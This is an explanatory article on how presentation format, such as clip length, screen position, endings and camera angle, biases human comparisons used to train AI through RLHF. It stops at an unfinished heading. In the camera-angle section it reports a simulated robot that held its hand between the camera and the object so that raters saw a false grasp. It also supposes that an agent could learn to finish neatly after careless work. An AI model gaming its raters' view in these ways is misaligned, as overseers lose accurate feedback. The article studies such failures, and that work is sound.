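# How Presentation Format Shapes Human Comparisons of AI Behavior

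## How do human comparisons train AI, and where can the display interfere?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of how those systems behave. Developers use it for tasks in which success is easy to recognize but hard to define, such as answering a worried question tactfully or getting a robot to clean a table. Usually, a person called the rater compares two pieces of AI behavior and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which behavior people will prefer. Developers then train the AI system to score well on those predictions. Public leaderboards also use comparisons to rank finished systems.

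Developers ask for comparisons because people find them manageable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent numerical scores. However, raters always judge a display of the behavior, such as two columns of text or two videos with a particular length and camera angle, each in a particular place on the screen. A format effect is a systematic change in judgments caused by the display rather than the behavior.

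### One comparison from start to finish

Christiano and colleagues tested their set-up on Atari games and simulated robots. It predates the chatbots that made RLHF famous, but every step is easy to see.

Hopper is one of the simulated robots. The agent, the program that controls the robot, attempts the task, and the full record of that attempt is a rollout. Software cuts short clips (papers also call them segments) out of the rollouts, and here each clip lasted between one and two seconds. The researchers trained several reward models at once, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which those models disagreed most.

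Raters were usually contractors with a short description of the task. They viewed two clips and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better one, the up arrow for a tie, or the down arrow for "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" removed the pair from the data.

The reward model learned from the stored choices to give each moment of behavior a number, and a clip's score was the sum of its numbers. Meanwhile, the agent kept practicing, using the reward model's numbers in place of a programmed score, and its newer attempts supplied newer clips. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

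The contractors' instructions made their judgments depend on the display from the start, because raters were to consider only events they saw in the clip. In the Atari games, a clip that contained the agent's death was "definitely bad", while a clip that began just after the death counted as average play, so starting the clip slightly later could improve the rating of the same rollout. In a balancing task, raters were to prefer an upright pendulum in view to one that had drifted off the side of the screen, regardless of what the second was doing off-screen. The researchers also removed a penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from the robot tasks, because a person watching cannot see torque.

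The training still worked. On the robot tasks, a human comparison was at least half as useful as one from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. But by affecting what people saw on the screen, the rules partly determined what the agent was rewarded for.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If behaviors A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

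$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two behaviors have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring behavior a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference in points between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both behaviors were good or both were bad. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its numbers to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

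Under the plain formula, the predicted chance of a wrong answer shrinks toward zero as the gap grows, but real people occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers fall on each clip, so the 73% becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%, and the prediction can't exceed 95%, however large the gap.

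With or without that adjustment, the model assumes that a choice depends only on the two behaviors and random error. Liu and colleagues describe it as a standard assumption that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the hidden scores. The formula has no term for the side of the screen, the length of the clip or what the rater saw a minute earlier. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) explain that for chatbots, this means developers take for granted that the interface either does not matter or is already good enough to draw out stable preferences.

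Their own experiments give reason for doubt. Participants learned a small delivery game on a grid, including how many points each event was worth, and then compared pairs of short routes. One group saw only the routes, a second also saw each route's points total, and a third saw each route's regret, a measure of how far its moves fell short of the best available ones. The two numbers can rank the routes differently, since a vehicle may be ahead on points when the clip ends even though the other vehicle made better decisions.

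Although nobody told participants to use the numbers, choices in both groups shifted toward the number on display. Each group had about 40 people, and chance would produce such a result less than one time in a hundred. Reward models fitted to these choices also led to near-optimal agents more often than reward models fitted to the first group's choices, at nearly every dataset size. This is direct evidence about judgments of AI behavior, but the experiment did not test layout alone, because the numbers gave participants real extra information about the routes. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the wording of the question, they found significant shifts in some settings and none in others.

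### Why more raters do not remove a format effect

Suppose two behaviors are equally good, but 60% of raters choose whichever is on the left, and behavior A always appears there. With 100 raters, A will get about 60 votes, give or take 5. With 10,000 raters, it will get 60% of the votes, give or take half a percentage point. The larger sample reduces the random error tenfold because individual slips in both directions cancel, but it doesn't reduce the bias toward the left.

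The Bradley–Terry model converts that 60% into a score gap of 0.4 in A's favor, and an agent that trains on the scores will come to behave more like A only because of A's position in the display. Allowing for 10% random answers raises the estimated gap to 0.45, because the model splits those answers evenly between the clips and treats the remaining lean toward A as a real preference.

One defense of current practice is that inconsistencies in the data average out at scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that when a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, this can accurately reflect a weak preference, and a model may reasonably learn from it. But a model should not learn variation that depends on surface wording or the order of presentation, and aggregation may not remove it.

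In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100, the raters who contradicted themselves most on similar prompts also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Errors that canceled out would not have these effects. Part of the 13-point gap may be a mathematical artifact, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look both severe and consistent. People were rating text, and the display never changed, so the results show that errors in feedback data can lean one way, but they don't show how much of the lean comes from format.

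### Position effects and content-linked effects

A shopper who cannot tell two jars of jam apart may take whichever one is on the right, so swapping the jars would change which one they buy. In comparisons of AI behavior, a position effect similarly favors whichever behavior appears in a certain place on the screen or in the order.

A content-linked effect follows an item wherever it appears. If a landlord photographs one apartment with a wide-angle lens and another with an ordinary one, the first looks roomier whether it is at the top or the bottom of the listings page.

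In the formula, a position effect of size $b$ turns the gap into $r_A - r_B + b$ when A is in the favored place and $r_A - r_B - b$ when B is. Swapping the two therefore exposes the effect, and a team can remove most of the resulting error by showing each item equally often in each place. A content-linked effect of size $c$ gives $r_A - r_B + c$ wherever A appears. The reward model cannot distinguish $c$ from quality, and swapping does not help. If one camera angle makes a certain gait look graceful, the robot learns that gait. To find the effect, the team has to show the same behavior in two different ways.

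Precautions against position effects are sometimes slight. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a survey in which people compared examples of self-driving. The survey identified the two options with labels instead of arrows or the terms "left/right" and "first/second". This removed a verbal cue, but the options still appeared in different places.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, offers a possible source of a content-linked effect. Five volunteers used the arrow keys to compare pairs of animations, each with its total reward printed above it as a tiebreaker for doubtful cases. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the animation with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. But each number stayed with its clip, and volunteers were meant to consult it when they could not decide, which is when a small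 influence can most easily change a choice.

### Where people compare AI behavior in 2026

The most familiar comparisons are between chat answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a screen from an earlier version of ChatGPT with two answers to one question and a request to choose between them. Depending on the application, developers use these choices to train later models or only to compare current ones. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request and use the customer's selection for training.

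The best-known public ranking site is Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. Visitors see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 visitors had cast more than 10 million votes, and that Arena's paid evaluation service for AI labs and other companies was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena also ranks systems that generate images and video, and in October 2026 it described training image models on 5 million pairwise votes. A consistent bias in such votes would affect both the rankings and the models trained on them.

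Side-by-side votes work less well for long agent runs, in which an AI system uses many tools to work through a job. Arena gave up pairwise votes for its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026. Instead, it assigns models to sessions at random and collects signals from each session separately, including the user's approval, complaints and corrections, and how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command. Length alone would make direct comparison hard, because about a third of recent sessions had at least 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of input in the final turn, roughly as much text as a novel.

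Research on the interface has not kept pace with this use. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested six ways of recording opinions by having 360 people judge text summaries and color-adjusted images. The paper dates from 2022, but in a note added on its release in 2026, the first author argues that measuring preferences is an interface design problem before it is a modeling problem, and extends the point to RLHF. The experiment varied how many items people judged at once and the controls they used to answer, but not clip length or camera angle.

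In a textbook, Lambert calls the interface for collecting preference data "more of an art than a science" and says that the effect of subtle changes in it is not well studied. This is one author's reading of the field, and it mainly concerns language models. For example, now that some models reason at length before answering, a user may take a very fast reply as a sign of a less intelligent model. The chapter on preference data ends with open questions, including whether and how a user interface's impact can be measured in the data.

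## How long should a clip be?

Short clips are quick to judge, so a rater can compare more of them, but they may leave out what matters. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari games. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. By switching to clips, Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

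### The shortest clip a rater can follow

The shortest possible clip is a single frame. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on comparisons of single frames and others on comparisons of clips. A program that knew the true reward made 700 comparisons for each agent in place of a human rater. Agents trained on single frames did much worse, and the researchers judged that these agents would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up. Still images could not confuse the program, so the single-frame agents did worse because each comparison gave the reward model too little information.

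With human raters, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so doubling a clip's length taught the reward model more, but less than twice as much. The researchers published no figures for this observation, but they used it to form a rule for choosing clip length. When clips were very short, raters took a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. Above a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true. Another team could apply the rule to its own task by timing a few raters at several clip lengths.

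Very short clips have two other drawbacks in Atari games. Raters often found longer clips easier to compare because they provided context. In some games, points are also so rare that two very short clips will usually tie at zero.

Even 1.7 seconds may have been too short for Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid, changing the color of its blocks. An agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. When a program made the comparisons from the game's true score, the agent eventually did about as well as one trained on the score itself. The clips were therefore long enough for comparisons based on the score, but Christiano and colleagues suggested that people may have found short clips of Qbert confusing.

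That explanation is a guess. The researchers trained only one agent per game on human comparisons and reported no Qbert run with longer clips. They also listed other possible reasons why human feedback sometimes worked less well than the program's, including labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work. They had expected some confusion, though, and told contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips often do not reveal what a game is about.

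### A budget of rater time

Longer clips make each comparison slower. Suppose a rater needs two seconds to get oriented in each new pair and then watches both clips, one after the other. If each clip lasts $L$ seconds, a comparison takes $2 + 2L$ seconds.

| Clip length | Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour | Share of time spent getting oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 seconds | 900 | 50% |
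| 5 seconds | 12 seconds | 300 | 17% |
| 30 seconds | 62 seconds | 58 | 3% |

The assumption of two seconds is realistic, because a comparison of 1.5-second clips would then take five seconds, the top of the three-to-five-second range that Christiano's team reported. Under this assumption, the reward model has to learn three times as much from a comparison of 5-second clips as from a comparison of 1-second clips for the longer clips to be worth the time, and more than 15 times as much from a comparison of 30-second clips.

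A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, however long the clips are, because it answers a single yes-or-no question. It carries much less if the rater is often wrong. By the standard formula from information theory, an answer that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time carries only about 0.03.

If raters were right 60% of the time with 1-second clips and 90% of the time with 5-second clips, an hour of rating short clips would yield about 26 bits of information. An hour of rating the longer clips would yield about 159 bits, even though raters would make only a third as many comparisons. But once raters can reliably see which behavior is better, making clips longer adds almost no information per answer and reduces the number of answers.

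### Why the best length depends on the budget

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) derives a related trade-off mathematically. The SP3O method trains an agent directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and assumes that raters judge a clip by what happens in it plus a guess about how the agent will do afterward. Under this assumption, a rater will prefer a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same.

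Suppose the rater's guess about the future can be wrong by up to $\nu$, and the rater has time to view $N$ time steps of behavior in total. If the clips are $L$ steps long, the error in estimating how well the agent performs will, with probability $1-\delta$, be no larger than

$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} \;+\; \frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The square-root term is sampling error. Longer clips use up the viewing budget faster, so the estimate rests on fewer clips, and making the clips four times as long doubles this error. The $\nu$ term comes from the rater's guess about what happens after the clip. A wrong guess counts in full when the clip is one step long, but it matters less in longer clips because the rater sees more of what happens and the guess concerns a more distant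 future that counts for less.

For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.95, lengthening clips from 5 steps to 20 reduces the guessing error from 81% of $\nu$ to 38%, but doubles the sampling error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on $N$, because a larger viewing budget shrinks only the sampling error. Teams with more rater time can therefore use longer clips.

Assmus and colleagues tested this prediction on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They tried eight clip lengths, from 5 to 40 steps, and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. On average over 4,000 training runs, the best length rose steadily with the budget.

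However, the rater was a program that used the true rewards and voted 50 times on each pair, so the experiment didn't account for fatigue or the time people need to work out what they are looking at. Human raters spend that time on every new pair, which favors somewhat longer clips than the formula does. The experiment therefore supports the general trade-off but doesn't establish how many seconds to show people.

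The same researchers found a similar pattern in text. They trained a language model to write less toxic continuations of a prompt, using an automatic toxicity scorer as the judge. Some methods compared whole continuations, while SP3O compared single sentences. As the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the whole-continuation methods reduced it more slowly. Every method compared about the same amount of text, but comparing sentences provided more separate judgments.

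### What a longer clip adds to each comparison

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, kept the number of comparisons fixed and changed only clip length. They generated 30 versions of a delivery game on a grid and cut clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 20 moves. A program chose the better clip in each pair, either by points earned or by regret, the shortfall from the best available moves. It made these choices both without errors and with random errors. For each length, they recorded how often the resulting agent was close to optimal.

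Longer clips helped most when the program counted points. Without errors, the average rank correlation between clip length and success was 0.80, where 1 would mean every increase in length improved the result and 0 would mean no relationship. With errors, the correlation was 0.51 and the improvement was smaller. When the program used regret instead, length had no significant effect without errors and only a minor effect with them.

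A likely reason is that a judge who counts points doesn't know what happens after the clip ends, so a longer clip shows them more of the consequences. Regret already takes the consequences into account, so a judge who uses it gains less from seeing them. Knox and colleagues also proved that if clips last only one move, even an unlimited number of comparisons based on points may not reveal what the agent should be trying to do.

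Human raters seem to be somewhere in between. The researchers illustrate the difference with two cars. One is speeding toward a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. The other escapes a crash with only a scrape. A judge who counts points prefers the first car because it has not lost any yet, but the researchers expected most people to prefer the second. In their experiment with 50 people and 1,812 comparisons, regret predicted the choices better than points did, so people do look beyond the end of a clip. But they can do this only if they understand the task well enough to predict what happens next. A viewer who has never played Qbert may not know that a character near the edge of the pyramid is about to fall off.

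Each dataset contained the same number of comparisons regardless of clip length, so the 20-move clips came with 20 times as much footage as the 1-move clips. The result agrees with Christiano and colleagues' finding that longer clips are more helpful per clip, but it does not show that they are more helpful per minute of a rater's time.

### Making room for the whole behavior

A clip can be too short for raters to judge the behavior it shows. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots one at a time. Six of them rated Hopper, a one-legged robot whose attempts could last up to 1,000 steps. The researchers decided that 50-step clips were too short to assess Hopper's behavior adequately, so they set a limit of 200 steps. They did not set it much higher because longer clips tend to make reward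 learning harder, as the model gets only one rating for several hundred steps and no indication of which ones earned it.

The instructions to raters help explain the choice of clip length. Falling over immediately was the worst behavior, and standing briefly before falling was the next worst. A single hop was better, and several hops in a row without falling were best. If a clip ended after one hop, a rater could not tell whether the robot was about to fall or keep going.

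The other robot, Reacher, is an arm that has to move its tip to a target and keep it there. Its attempts lasted only 50 steps, so a 50-step clip showed the whole attempt, although a clip of that length was too short to judge the first robot. The viewing time for a given number of steps also varies. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, 1.5 seconds contained between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task.

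Kharyal and colleagues reported no comparison of ratings at the two lengths, so their choice is a practical judgment. Their Hopper clips also varied in length, ending early when the robot fell early, so shorter clips usually showed worse behavior. Length was therefore a real clue to quality, but a team that cuts clips to different lengths for other reasons could mislead raters who have learned to rely on it.

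### What video-quality tests found

The most direct experiment on clip length with human viewers comes from research on video compression, where engineers show people an original video and a damaged copy to find out how visible the damage is. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, recommends 10-second videos for these tests. Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested whether shorter videos would be enough in *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*.

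The researchers recruited 24 postgraduate students and excluded one whose scores failed a standard outlier test. The four source videos showed a large house from the air, a group of bottles and cans, a revolving cage with feathers on it, and rippling water beside a rock. The researchers made five damaged copies of each video, four compressed to different levels and one blurred. They cut every original and copy into clips of 1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds.

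In each trial, students watched one version, then a gray screen for three seconds, then the other version. They marked which was worse and gave each a quality score. The original came first or second at random. Every student completed 100 trials in five blocks, each with a single clip length, and the order of the blocks was also random.

The researchers measured accuracy by how much higher students scored the original than the damaged copy. On a 100-point scale, the average gap was 24 points. The gap widened steadily as clips grew from 1.5 to 7 seconds, then narrowed slightly at 10, but the differences were very small. Students did significantly worse with 1.5-second clips than with clips of 5, 7 or 10 seconds, and results for those three lengths did not differ significantly.

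Extra time helped mainly when the damage was moderate. With the heaviest compression and with blur, the faults were so obvious that 1.5 seconds was enough. With the lightest compression, the faults were hard to see at any length, and extra time helped less. Longer clips of AI behavior may likewise be most useful when the difference between two behaviors is visible but not obvious.

Of the 23 students, 12 said 5 seconds was the shortest clip they felt confident judging. Eight said 3 seconds, two said 7 and one said 1.5, so all of them named lengths below the recommended 10 seconds. Mercer Moss and colleagues concluded that 5 seconds was enough for this kind of test. With 5-second clips and 5 seconds to vote, a trial would take 15 seconds instead of 25, or 40% less time.

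These viewers were spotting compression faults, not judging behavior. A compression fault is usually visible throughout a video, so a viewer who misses it in the first second can find it in the next, whereas a robot may drop a cup only once. The researchers deliberately chose videos whose content changed little, and they limited their advice to such videos and to this way of showing them. Their result is a useful guide to how long people need to notice a constant flaw, such as a robot's limp, but it does not show how long a clip must be to include an important event.

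Accuracy fell for three of the videos between 7 and 10 seconds but kept rising for the fourth, which showed bottles and cans. In its last three seconds, the camera stood still and viewers could see motionless text, on which faults are easier to spot. The researchers suspected that this change in content, rather than the extra time, raised accuracy, especially if viewers give more weight to the end of a clip.

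Much longer videos may make viewers less critical of picture quality. Mercer Moss and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated videos one at a time. Viewers gave higher quality scores to videos of 60, 120 and 240 seconds than to videos of 10, 15 and 30 seconds, with no significant differences within either group. The effect was strongest for the least compressed videos. The researchers suggested that people watching longer videos become absorbed in the content.

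It is unclear whether this would happen with AI behavior, where raters have to judge the content itself. Even if it did, equal leniency toward two clips of the same length would not favor either one. But raters who stop noticing small faults would find it harder to tell two good performances apart, and they could favor a long clip over a short one.

### Clips that are too alike

Longer clips do not help much if both show nearly the same behavior. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) had people compare clips of simulated robots, with instructions such as choosing the one that ran fastest. People chose the better clip less often as the difference in true reward between the clips shrank.

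Common methods for choosing pairs make this problem worse. For example, Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most, to ask people only about what the models had not yet learned. But Mu and colleagues showed mathematically that, under simple assumptions, this rule tends to select clips of nearly equal quality.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If the models' estimates differ from the true gap between two clips by up to one point in either direction, a true gap of zero produces predictions from 27% to 73%, which looks like strong disagreement. A true gap of four points produces predictions from 95% to 99%. The uncertainty about the gap is the same in both cases, but the selection rule strongly favors the pair that a person will find hardest to judge. Christiano's team had already noticed that their rule made performance worse on some tasks,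 but did not trace this to clips that looked alike.

In S-EPOA, the agent learns a variety of behaviors before any comparisons, without being told which are good. The software then favors pairs of clips on which the reward models disagree and whose behaviors have different expected rewards.

The researchers tested this with a program that answered at random whenever two attempts were too close in total reward. In one running task, S-EPOA raised the share of pairs the program could tell apart from 33% under the usual selection rule to 48%. In a second task the share rose from 24% to 46%, but in two tasks with a four-legged robot it rose by only two or three percentage points. People who labeled small sets of pairs also agreed with the true reward more often when S-EPOA had selected the pairs.

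Selecting only easy pairs would create the opposite problem. If one robot runs and the other lies on its back, every rater will answer correctly, but the reward model can probably predict the answer already. S-EPOA tries to select pairs that are both easy to judge and informative by keeping the models' disagreement in its selection score.

### Clips from different stages of a task

Two clips can also be so different that raters have no sensible way to compare them. To open a window, a robot arm must grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows a neat grasp and the other a clumsy pull, a rater has to decide whether to favor the better movement or the greater progress.

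Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) found in *STAIR* that people tend to reward progress. They cut 20-step clips from an expert agent's attempts at the window task and asked people which clip in each pair did more to achieve the goal. People clearly preferred clips that started later. Since all the clips came from the same expert, the later ones were not necessarily more skillful. The raters' answers were reasonable given the question, but they would teach a reward model mostly that the end of the task is better than the beginning, which is of little use to a robot still trying to grasp the handle.

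Making both clips slightly longer would not solve this, because one might still show the grasp and the other the pull. Showing the whole task would put both behaviors on equal terms, but would allow far fewer comparisons. STAIR instead pairs clips from the same stage. It learns a distance between situations based on how easily the agent can get from one to the other, and treats situations that are close together as part of the same stage. For each pair of clips, it averages four distances: between the two starts, between the two ends, and from the start of each clip to the end of the other. The average is low if both clips show the same part of the task and neither covers too much of it, so the method also discourages clips long enough to run from one stage into the next.

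In tests on a door-opening task, a program compared the clips by their true reward. With 500 comparisons, agents trained with STAIR succeeded 52% of the time, while agents trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method that selects pairs by disagreement, succeeded 20% of the time. These results varied widely between runs. With 2,000 comparisons the rates were 78% and 29%, and with 10,000 they were almost 100% and 93%.

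Stage confusion never affected the program's answers, so the improvement came from asking more informative questions. In a test with human labelers, Luan and colleagues confirmed that people recognized STAIR's pairs as coming from the same stage more often than PEBBLE's, but not that people answered questions about those pairs more accurately.

S-EPOA and STAIR are compatible. A useful pair shows two agents doing the same part of a task, one visibly better than the other.

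### Labeling a long video in short pieces

Video generators allow more exact matching. A developer can generate two videos from the same text prompt, but they may differ in movement, camera work and timing. If one shows less motion, it may also contain fewer visible faults, and a rater could prefer it for that reason alone. A generator trained on such choices could learn to avoid movement.

The developer could instead start with a real video, add noise to two copies of it, and have the generator turn each noisy copy back into a clean video. If the noise leaves the outline of the action intact, the two results will have similar overall motion but differ in details, such as whether a hand keeps its shape. A rater then can't favor one video just because less happens in it.

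Because the videos follow the same course, raters can compare matching short segments instead of giving one verdict on the whole pair. If one video is better until a hand becomes distorted near the end, separate votes let the generator learn which part was good and which was not, whereas a single vote applies to the entire video.

Recordings of agents are harder to match in this way. Two robots may start in the same position, but once they act differently, the tenth second of one attempt may have no counterpart in the other. The decisive moment may also come long before its consequences, particularly in the long work logs of software agents, so raters who judge each short piece separately could miss it.

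## Do the chosen moments, camera angle and speed change the verdict?

A reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores, so a stumble lowers the total by the same amount whether it happens in the first second or the last. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this assumes raters don't care when things happen within a clip. They added that it would also be reasonable to weight moments by their timing, or to infer the weights from raters' choices. The assumption may do little harm for clips of one or two seconds, but research on memory gives reason to doubt it for longer ones.

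### How people sum up an experience

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for 30 more as the water warmed by about one degree and became less unpleasant, though still unpleasant. Some students had the long trial first and others had it second.

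The researchers then asked which trial the students would rather repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Students had reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by an average of 2.65 points in the long trial's extra half minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly.

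The results fit the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. The worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad, but the long trial ended better. Duration has surprisingly little effect on such judgments, a pattern known as duration neglect. On average the students judged correctly which trial was longer, but made little use of this when choosing.

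Raters judge an agent's behavior rather than their own feelings, so an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe is closer to their job. Participants read discomfort scores that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it added five more minutes of discomfort. The worst and last scores together explained 94% of the variation in judgments, and adding duration explained only 3% more.

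The evidence on endings from film clips is more mixed. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students pleasant clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and unpleasant ones, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version about half a minute long and another roughly three times as long. Students moved a slider to show how they felt while watching, then rated the whole clip. Once the researchers accounted for the peak and the ending, duration had almost no correlation with the overall ratings (0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones).

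The ending of a pleasant clip helped predict its rating even after accounting for the peak, but the ending of an unpleasant clip did not. Feelings about the unpleasant clips tended to worsen until the end, so the peak and the ending nearly coincided and the experiment could hardly separate their effects.

Raters who give extra weight to the end of a robot's performance may not be making a mistake, unlike people who choose more pain over less. If a robot carries a plate carefully across a room and then drops it, the last second decides whether the job succeeded. The reward model's simple sum may be wrong because it doesn't give that second extra weight.

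### The last seconds of a video

Engineers have found a similar pattern in judgments of picture quality, even though the ending is no more important than the rest of the video. In *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures* (1995), Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues showed viewers 30-second videos with compression faults. Identical faults changed the rating by about half a point more on a five-point scale when they came in the last ten seconds than in the first ten. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe this as viewers giving the final ten seconds 10% more weight. Half a point is 10% of five points, but that is a shift in the rating, not a difference in how much weight viewers gave those seconds.

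*Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) also found that 30-second videos got lower ratings when the worst picture quality came at the end instead of the beginning. How long a fault lasted made little difference, and the severity of the worst fault predicted ratings best. When viewers rated the picture continuously as they watched, the ending no longer carried extra weight.

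That suggests a remedy for long clips, but it may not always work. The students in the cold-water experiment reported their discomfort continuously and still preferred the longer trial, which had the better ending. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without continuous reports, a similar share of participants (24 of 37) chose the longer trial.

Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, described the pull of the ending with a formula. Their viewers rated a three-minute video continuously and also gave overall ratings to segments of 10 to 180 seconds. In the model that links the two kinds of rating, the weight of a moment shrinks exponentially with its distance from the end. In simplified form, a moment $d$ seconds before the end gets the weight

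$$w(d) = e^{-d/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight fades. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 seconds, a value chosen only for illustration. In a 30-second clip, the opening moment then counts for 5% as much as the last. In a 1.5-second clip it counts for 86% as much, so very short clips largely avoid the problem.

### Two clips with the same total

Suppose two robots each stack boxes for 30 seconds. Robot A starts well and gets worse, while robot B does the reverse. The last column of the table shows the totals for a rater who gives the final ten seconds 1.5 times as much weight as the rest.

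| | First 10 seconds | Middle 10 seconds | Last 10 seconds | Plain total | Rater's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Robot B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |

Based on the plain totals, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that each robot would win half the time. But the rater sees a one-point gap and picks robot B 73% of the time. This effect is content-linked because it follows robot B's better ending, so swapping the clips on the screen doesn't change it.

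How much harm this does depends on how the software cuts the clips. If it cuts them at random points, the same movement will come early in some clips and late in others, so much of the extra weight will even out. If every clip runs to the end of an attempt, the closing movements always get the extra weight, so the reward model will overvalue them and a robot could learn to finish neatly after careless work. This is an inference from studies of feelings and picture faults, not from comparisons of AI behavior.

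Instructions to raters can settle part of the question. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to keep its tip near a target, Christiano and colleagues told raters that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. This should discourage raters from choosing a clip for its best moment. But the instruction did not cover the order of near and far periods, so raters could still judge an arm that drifted away from the target differently from one that approached it.

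The choice of moment can also make one agent look better than another when it is not playing any better. One Atari clip might come from an advanced level and the other from the first level, so the researchers told raters to ignore how an agent had reached its situation, including whether it had more lives left. They did not report how well raters followed these instructions.

### What the camera angle hides

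A video has only one viewpoint at a time, and an agent can end up exploiting it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research as the Atari and robot experiments, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp.

A flat image gives few clues to depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. If raters approve of both, the reward model gives both a high score, and training does not push the agent toward the real grasp if the false one is easier. This can happen without any intent to deceive. More raters watching from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

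This is direct evidence, though from a single case, that the display can change what an AI system learns from human comparisons. OpenAI did not publish how often the false grasp fooled raters, or how often raters still made mistakes after the change.

Camera angle can affect judgments even when it hides nothing important. For *Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter and Irvine (1986) filmed a staged confession to police from several angles. Viewers who saw mainly the suspect thought the police had used the least pressure, those who saw mainly the interrogator thought the police had used the most, and those who saw both equally fell in between. In later experiments by Lassiter's group, the camera angle also changed verdicts in simulated trials. The usual explanation is that people see whoever stands out visually as the cause of what happens.

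If the same holds for AI behavior, a camera that follows a robot working alongside a person could lead raters to credit the robot too much for a success or blame it too much for an accident. This too is an inference, because Lassiter's viewers were judging people.

### What a log leaves out

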